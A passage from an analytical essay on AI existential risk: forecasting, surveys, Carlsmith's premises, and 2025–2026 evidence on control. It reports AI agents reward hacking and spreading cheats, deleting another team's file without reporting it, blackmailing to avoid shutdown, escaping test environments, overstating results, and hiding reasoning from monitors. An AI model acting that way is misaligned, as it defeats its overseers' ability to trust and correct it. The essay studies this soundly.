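So AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. The prediction still holds as worded, though AI closed a large gap in about a year. If people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy, the bots' scores should level off near where they are now. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) offers some support for a limit. Of the 527 human and AI forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August, none reliably beat the market prices they received with the questions. But this may only mean that markets are hard to beat with the information now available. Weather a week ahead also looked like pure chance until satellites and better models made it partly predictable.

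The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor object that many tests ask people only to change an opinion or give up a small sum, such as a £20 bonus. That objection applies to a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had personal information about the other person. It applies less to an experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published the same year. People earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a human or an AI model tried to persuade them to choose particular answers. The AI was more persuasive even though the human persuaders were paid for success, and when it argued for wrong answers, people earned less. The stakes were small, and participants were misled about what was in their interest rather than persuaded to ignore it. Nobody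 has shown that AI is better than a skilled con artist at getting people to ruin themselves, but the experiment counts somewhat against the essay's prediction.

Even if both predictions held, AI could surpass people at other things that matter for control. A system could, for example, be no better than a good analyst at predicting elections but far better than any person at breaking into computers. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he changed his mind about AI forecasters partly because AI can now solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company, but whether AI has solved those problems doesn't depend on his opinion.

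### What slow adoption leaves out

Critics reply that slow adoption across society does not limit what happens inside an AI company, which can use its newest system to write code and design experiments without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. During training and testing, that system also runs on the company's own computers, where it could do harm before any customer uses it. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) partly concede this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, written after AI agents broke out of their developers' tests that year. They write that they had paid too little attention to the dangers of development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

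Past technologies also did not pursue goals. A steamboat boiler could explode, but it could not plan a way around its safety valve. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that institutions have always had to deal with people who pursue goals against them, and that banks have defenses against thieves who study their locks. This answer holds if the AI is about as capable as a human thief. To defend against a much more capable AI, a bank would need other AI systems, and it would have to be sure it could trust them.

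By November 2026 the two had restated their position with a colleague. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organization called STABL and give four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed at which people and organizations change will limit the pace of transformation more than the capabilities of AI will.
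- Existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
- Society needs many defenses against AI risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, now the most neglected, should become central.

They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to measure it. So far, they say, AI does much better on research tasks whose answers are easy to check than on open-ended ones, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests.

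This position is more demanding than the one they took in 2025, when the original essay said that control needed no technical breakthroughs. They now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem, and that companies will solve it only by investing enough in better methods. They remain cautiously optimistic, but their optimism now depends more explicitly on what companies and governments do.

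### The claim that extinction warnings serve the industry

Other skeptics ask who benefits from talk of extinction. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in Prospect, Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public. In Ball's view, technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand, and an invention that might end the world makes them seem even more brilliant. If progress is also inevitable, the public can only trust these men to handle it. Ball thinks journalists should challenge this framing instead of arguing about percentages.

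The linguist Emily Bender has long made a similar argument, including in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). In May 2026 she told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Sinha argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026) that panic about rogue machines and hype about utopia rely on the same misleading metaphors.

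The companies have a financial motive to exaggerate. An article in Salon (2026) explains that investors pay much more for a company they expect to grow. In a simple model, a share is worth next year's payout divided by the gap between the return investors want and the rate at which payouts grow. If investors want 8% a year, the share is worth about 33 times the next payout when payouts grow by 5% a year, but only about 17 times when they grow by 2%. A warning that a product might take over the world also suggests that it will be very powerful, which may help keep growth expectations high.

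But many of the people who give these warnings have left the industry or want to shut it down. The debate Ball describes began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%, and in September 2026 Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the industry's most ambitious work, so their warnings are unlikely to be advertising for it.

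People in the AI industry also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need, and he probably has as much to gain from enthusiasm about AI as anyone. Maynard (2026), in *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, reports that Huang called AI safety an engineering problem that the companies are well placed to solve, and said that alarm about AI was doing harm. If a financial interest were enough to discredit the warnings, it would discredit Huang's reassurance too.

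Ball thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth, which gives him a partial answer to the resignations. Giving up a job is evidence that Coxon and Hinton are sincere, but they could sincerely believe the myth and be wrong about the future. Still, someone who thinks they are wrong has to find the mistake in their reasons. Tobacco companies had an obvious motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but doctors settled the question by studying smokers.

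## The view that the outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do

Some researchers think AI could end or displace humanity but see no good reason to be nearly certain either way. They expect people's future decisions to change the odds. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed that July, calls a much better future possible but "not guaranteed" and asks for the means to slow AI development if necessary.

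People who hold this view can differ tenfold in their estimates of the risk and still agree that it should shape policy, because even a small chance of extinction is worth reducing. They usually estimate the risk in parts, listing either what would have to go wrong or what could save humanity.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, listed what would have to go wrong. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith put a probability on each of six claims about the period up to 2070:

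1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
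6. This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability assumes that all the earlier claims are true, so the chance that all six are true is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith gave the third claim only 40% because a system can be safe without being perfectly aligned, as long as it behaves well in the situations it meets. Tests would also expose many bad systems before anyone used them. But a system might pretend to be safe, or a company might release a bad one anyway to keep up with a rival. The fourth claim requires people to have ignored or mishandled earlier warnings. As for the fifth, a disaster costing $1 trillion, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of defeating humanity, and people might finally act after it. The last 5% of doubt allows for the possibility that AI systems would make something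 good of the future, as Sutton hopes.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives Carlsmith's 2021 estimate that there was a 52% chance people would have both the ability and a strong incentive to build such systems by 2070. Multiplying the other four gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe if both conditions were met. Progress in AI since then is mostly relevant to the first two claims. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 5% to 10%. Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

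He did not consider these figures stable. With the lowest and highest numbers he found reasonable, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with worked on it because they were already worried.

### Four barriers

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what could save humanity, and find four possibilities:

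- Scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Humanity bans research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that lead them to leave people alone.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would do harm.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and lastingly, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a world where AI systems rule but people still run their private lives.

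Cappelen and colleagues see a serious challenge to each kind of survival. Companies are spending enormous sums on removing scientific obstacles to more advanced AI. A ban would need the whole world's agreement, though each country could gain by cheating. AI systems might come into conflict with people over resources, or because people plan to control them. And the more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable oversight has to be. Cappelen and colleagues also look a few thousand years ahead, which makes scientific obstacles and bans much less secure. A scientific obstacle that held AI back for 50 years would be a great relief to people now, but it would matter little over thousands of years.

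They compare the situation to tossing up to four coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. If each barrier has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 90% each, the chance is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An optimist who gives each barrier a 10% chance of failing gets one in ten thousand. Moderate disagreement about each barrier can therefore lead to very large disagreement about the overall risk.

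These numbers are right only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier barriers have failed. For example, the last number must be the chance that oversight fails in a world where science found no limit, no ban held, and some AI systems have goals that would lead them to destroy humanity. Overseeing those systems is much harder than overseeing today's chatbots, so methods that usually work on chatbots may fail far more often on them.

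Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that science or a ban will stop AI in time still needs to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk down to 5%. This usefully challenges anyone who is sure that things will be fine. But the figure depends, as they acknowledge, on their list of four barriers being complete. A fifth barrier with a 50% chance of working would halve every risk estimate.

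### Why multiplying can mislead

Breaking a risk into many steps can make it look smaller than it is. Most people hesitate to give any claim about the future a probability above 90%. If they give 90% to each of ten steps, the combined probability is 35%, and with 20 steps it is 12%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. His win alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and should have better than even odds at the fourth.

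Carlsmith knew of this problem and rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, since he already knew his earlier answer. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide necessary steps. His total leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as people building dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

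Soares, commenting on the same premises, put the risk above 77%. He thinks survival requires many things to go right. If humanity needs four heads in a row to survive, the four fair coins that gave a 6% chance of catastrophe give a 94% chance. Which view is correct depends on, for instance, whether good oversight would be enough without alignment or people need both.

Failures that share a cause push the risk up too. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. Either controlling AI is hard, and each of the four barriers has a 90% chance of failing, or it is easy, and each has a 10% chance. Seen on its own, each barrier has a 50% chance of failing, so a careless forecaster would multiply four 50s and get 6%. The true chance is the average of the two cases:

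(0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) / 2 ≈ 33%

The careless forecaster forgot that each failure is evidence that the problem is hard, and should have multiplied the chances of each barrier failing given that all the earlier ones had failed. Once the first barrier has failed, the chance that the second will fail rises from 50% to 82%, and the chances for the later ones rise to about 89% and 90%.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates draws a more optimistic lesson from the same kind of uncertainty. He argues that when estimates for each step range over several orders of magnitude, the average is misleading because a few very dangerous possibilities dominate it. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But in the example above, the risk is almost zero in one of the two cases, and the 33% average is still the right guide to how careful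 people should be. Bates's presentation is more helpful for research because it shows how much people would gain by finding out which case is true.

### What AI researchers say

The most cited survey is the one AI Impacts ran in 2023 among 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one version of the question, researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

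The wording of the question affected the answers. In the 2022 edition, the median was also 5% for AI advances in general, but 10% when the question mentioned humans losing control of AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all routes together. The respondents evidently had no settled number in mind and gave a higher one when the question was more vivid.

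Survey results also depend on who answers. About 20,000 researchers were invited to take the 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven did. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of people who fear AI. A public event on AI risk at Harvard is an extreme example of self-selection. Before it began, the audience answered a similar question with a mean of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The organizers had changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced since the survey, but people who expect catastrophe are also more likely to attend such an event.

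UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that used an open question to ask more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about disinformation, which is already here. But it shows that a median of 5% doesn't mean the typical researcher is deeply worried about extinction.

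More recent surveys have mostly asked about something other than the probability of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favor that whether they put the probability of extinction at 5% or 50%, so the answer is a judgment about policy more than a forecast. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners in spring 2026 and reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. A catastrophe can be much less severe than extinction, though.

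*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk. The models learned from human writing, including these surveys, so their answer is closer to a summary of human opinion than to an independent estimate.

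Some of the disagreement among experts may come from what they have read. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the survey found that one camp sees AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and that the experts' risk estimates depend partly on how much they know about the main ideas in AI safety. Learning about the subject may make people more worried, but worried people are also more likely to read about it.

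Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Interviewees at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies.

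### Specialists and superforecasters

Because AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought specialists together with superforecasters and had them spend months trying to change one another's minds. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* reports that 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' was about 3%. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters said about 1% and the specialists about 6%, and both groups considered AI the most likely cause. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because AI, unlike a virus, could hunt down the survivors.

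The arguments hardly narrowed the gap. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, spent eight weeks with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 0.1%. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes a later project in which Good Judgment had superforecasters estimate the probability of each of Carlsmith's premises. Separate estimates are more useful than a single total because they show which step people doubt.

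It's not obvious whether to believe the specialists or the superforecasters. Specialists may have chosen their field because they were already afraid, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years. Grace and Young (2024) say in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that they know of no group that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead.

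The tournament also included short-term questions whose answers are now known. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to distrust very low risk estimates that assume slow progress, but it is little evidence about what a superintelligence would do once built.

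### The statements of September 2026

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake for civilization. He said that staff at Anthropic had absorbed it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

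Nolan reports that two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Paul Christiano then said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

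Hubinger's estimate is a much stronger claim than the 10% in the 2022 survey, though Nolan calls the two numbers close. The survey set no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment, while Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone within ten years. Hubinger and Marks know more than most people about how well alignment methods work, so their view of those methods deserves a lot of weight. But the probability also depends on whether governments would intervene and whether some people would survive, and they have no such advantage in judging those questions.

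### What a personal probability means

People in the field call such a number p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that there is no standard method for calculating it and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be estimating the chance of different events over different time periods.

When Hubinger says more than 10%, he means he thinks AI is more likely to kill everyone within a decade than he is to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. There are no past cases to base this number on, and one decade would not test it much. Suppose someone gives Hubinger's 10% and a skeptic's 0.1% each a 50% chance of being right. If humanity is still here in 2036, her confidence in Hubinger should fall only to about 47%, because both he and the skeptic thought survival was likely.

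His number also includes a guess about what people will do. If governments heeded the warning and prevented a disaster, that would not show he was wrong to give it. A probability alone also doesn't determine how people should act. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all mentioned chances of about 10% to 25% in interviews while their companies kept building more powerful AI.

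### Whether choices matter

A probability below 100% does not by itself show that people can influence the outcome. Astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth because they didn't know its path precisely, but that path was already settled. Likewise, someone could have a p(doom) of 10% and still think the nature of intelligence has already settled the outcome.

Showing that a choice matters requires comparing the probability of catastrophe with and without it. Suppose Clara and David both think there is a 50% chance that governments will agree on strict safety rules, and both put the overall risk of catastrophe, or p(doom), at 10%. Clara thinks the risk is 10% with or without the rules, while David thinks it is 2% with them and 18% without. Only David has a reason to campaign for the rules.

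The middle position therefore needs evidence that people can change the odds, and the breakdowns show where to look for it. Of the four barriers, only the scientific obstacles are largely outside human control. People decide whether to impose a ban, and alignment and oversight depend on how much work people put into them and whether companies wait for the results. Carlsmith's third and fourth premises also depend on how careful companies are and how they respond to early failures. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude, which suggests he doesn't think the outcome is fixed.

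How much strengthening one barrier lowers the risk depends on how likely the others are to work. If each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of success, raising oversight's chance to 60% lowers the risk from 6.25% to 5%. If each has only a 10% chance, raising oversight's to 20% lowers the risk from about 66% to 58%. The same ten-point improvement lowers the risk by about six times as many percentage points under the more pessimistic estimate, because the other barriers are much more likely to fail.

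## What AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show about control and speed

People can lower the risk of an AI catastrophe only if they notice what is going wrong and have time to fix it. Pessimists and optimists therefore disagree on two factual questions. The first is whether capable AI systems acquire aims their makers did not intend, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict from the way training works. The second is whether AI will improve slowly enough for people to find and correct their mistakes. When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, researchers mostly had to speculate about both questions, but they can now run experiments on systems that do real work.

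### How often AI systems cheat

Much of the evidence about the aims of AI systems concerns reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. When an AI system cheats like this, training has probably taught it to pass the check rather than do the work its makers wanted.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In one set of tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings of characters in simulated computer systems while following explicit rules. All five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告*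 (茄子, 2026). The models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and their written reasoning did not reveal every case.

Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that Anthropic had restricted access to it, so a more capable model does not necessarily cheat more. AISI thinks the rate of cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. Results from Gray Swan, a security startup, support this. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates below come from Gray Swan's page and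 from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

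The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google DeepMind's three models alone range from 8% to 63%. Training a capable model with present methods therefore does not have to produce frequent cheating. That is encouraging, but the danger to everyone else may depend more on the worst widely used system than on the best. Even low rates add up across many agents. If 100 agents each have an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%.

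### Cheating that spreads

One cheating agent matters more if others copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether they do, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests of their code was faulty, and code could pass it only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

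In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, having learned a method that worked.

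The agents' aims do not seem to have changed much. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but every agent followed the rules on the second. The argument for extinction requires a goal that lasts from one situation to the next, and this behavior looks more like picking up a local custom. Agents with longer memories might carry the custom further.

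Google DeepMind saw similar behavior when it set 100 agents to work on mathematical proofs. The agents were told not to cheat, but 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. tbreak reports that after 37 genuine solutions, the agents "solved" the other 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned the others or filed complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

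Early warnings can reduce cheating among AI agents. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 cheated after one honest warning, and two after a second warning. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. Much therefore depends on the program that accepts the work, which people can fix without changing the model. The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, but in another team's study, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

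All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes one in which bad behavior seems to have spread between agents, but the agents most exposed to it were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

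### What training can and cannot fix

If training produces unwanted behavior, better training might remove it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a case in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Across three kinds of scenario (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

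Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios very similar to the test lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues got the same result with 1/28 as much text of a different kind, in which the AI advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader audit. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

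Bensinger's complaint that companies only patch symptoms fits the first remedy better than it fits the advice training, which improved behavior in situations quite unlike those used in training. However, Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work, and they do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) show how that can happen. They trained a model with a visible measure of its own payoff, such as a balance or a score, and it learned to pursue that number at the expense of its real task, even in areas where it had not trained.

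Anthropic's later work is also less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. After the blackmail results had improved, Anthropic published cases from simulated workplaces in which agents altered records or hid changes to code. So only some training carries over to new situations, and researchers mostly find out which by testing it.

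*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment that bears directly on the comparison between training and the sweet tooth. The researchers first trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. The same rewarded behavior can therefore lead to more than one set of values, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But the developers had some influence over which values each model learned, because they chose the documents.

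In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. A good record cannot settle that worry, because it can't rule out rare cheating. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a faulty test accept a cheat 84 times and reported the fault every time. But a model that cheated 3.5% of the time would have a 5% chance of a record that clean. Researchers would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule out a cheating rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence.

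Even 30,000 runs would not be enough if the system behaved differently when it could get away with something serious. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Researchers can safely stage only imitations of these, and a capable system might recognize them as imitations.

### Two readings of the 2026 incidents

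In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted outside their permitted environments during tests, in some cases reaching real computer systems that belonged to other organizations. The harm was fairly small.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe two interpretations of these incidents. Many people in AI safety see an alignment failure that will get worse, because more capable agents will learn to reason covertly and will do more damage when they escape. Security professionals mostly think that companies neglected basic precautions and can repair the safeguards that failed.

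Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agree with the security professionals. They think existing methods would have prevented the best-known incident, and that companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them. But they don't think control is a solved problem, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) combines the two readings of the company's own incidents. It blames poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. Better security could have prevented the incidents, but the models would still have had these faults. Security may be enough to contain models with their current abilities, but it is less reassuring if they become better at bypassing it every few months.

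Kapoor and Narayanan also take some comfort in the fact that the agents' behavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. User reports show a similar pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, and the AI model that sorted them rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. But people can report only what they notice, so neither kind of evidence can show how much misbehavior stayed hidden.

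Misbehavior may also be getting easier to hide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Researchers who read what a model writes will therefore see less of what it does. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

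### How to tell the readings apart

The alignment reading gains support if agents still escape as often after companies adopt the control methods they already know about, or if each new generation then escapes more often under the same safeguards. The safeguards reading gains support if escapes instead become rare while agents become more capable. It would also help to know whether cheating rates keep falling in tests that models have not trained on and cannot recognize.

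A fall in reported incidents is ambiguous, though, because agents might have become better at hiding them. Companies could check by using two different monitors. Suppose one watches what agents do and catches 40 violations in a month, while the other inspects their internal activity and catches 30, with 20 violations on both lists. The second monitor caught half of the first one's 40, so its 30 are probably about half of all violations, which puts the total near 60. Together the monitors found 50, so about 10 escaped both.

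Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish they cannot see. It assumes that the two monitors miss things independently. An agent skilled enough to fool one might also fool the other, in which case 10 is too low. The estimate is still more informative than a count of known incidents. The safeguards are probably working if the estimated total falls and the share that escapes both monitors does not grow. Growth in that share is a reason to worry, even if the number of known incidents falls.

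### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

How long people have to make such repairs depends partly on recursive self-improvement. AI systems already do some AI research, but it is less clear whether they have sped it up.

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability kept rising at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

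AI could write most of the code without speeding up research much, because coding is only part of the work. If writing code takes up 30% of a research project, doing it instantly makes the project only about 1.4 times as fast. Problems may also get harder as the field advances, which would offset some of the gain.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, and he has a product to promote, but he may have seen newer results. The two statements are also compatible, because AI could contribute a lot to each new model while overall progress continued at its old pace.

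Experiments on separate parts of research give mixed results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

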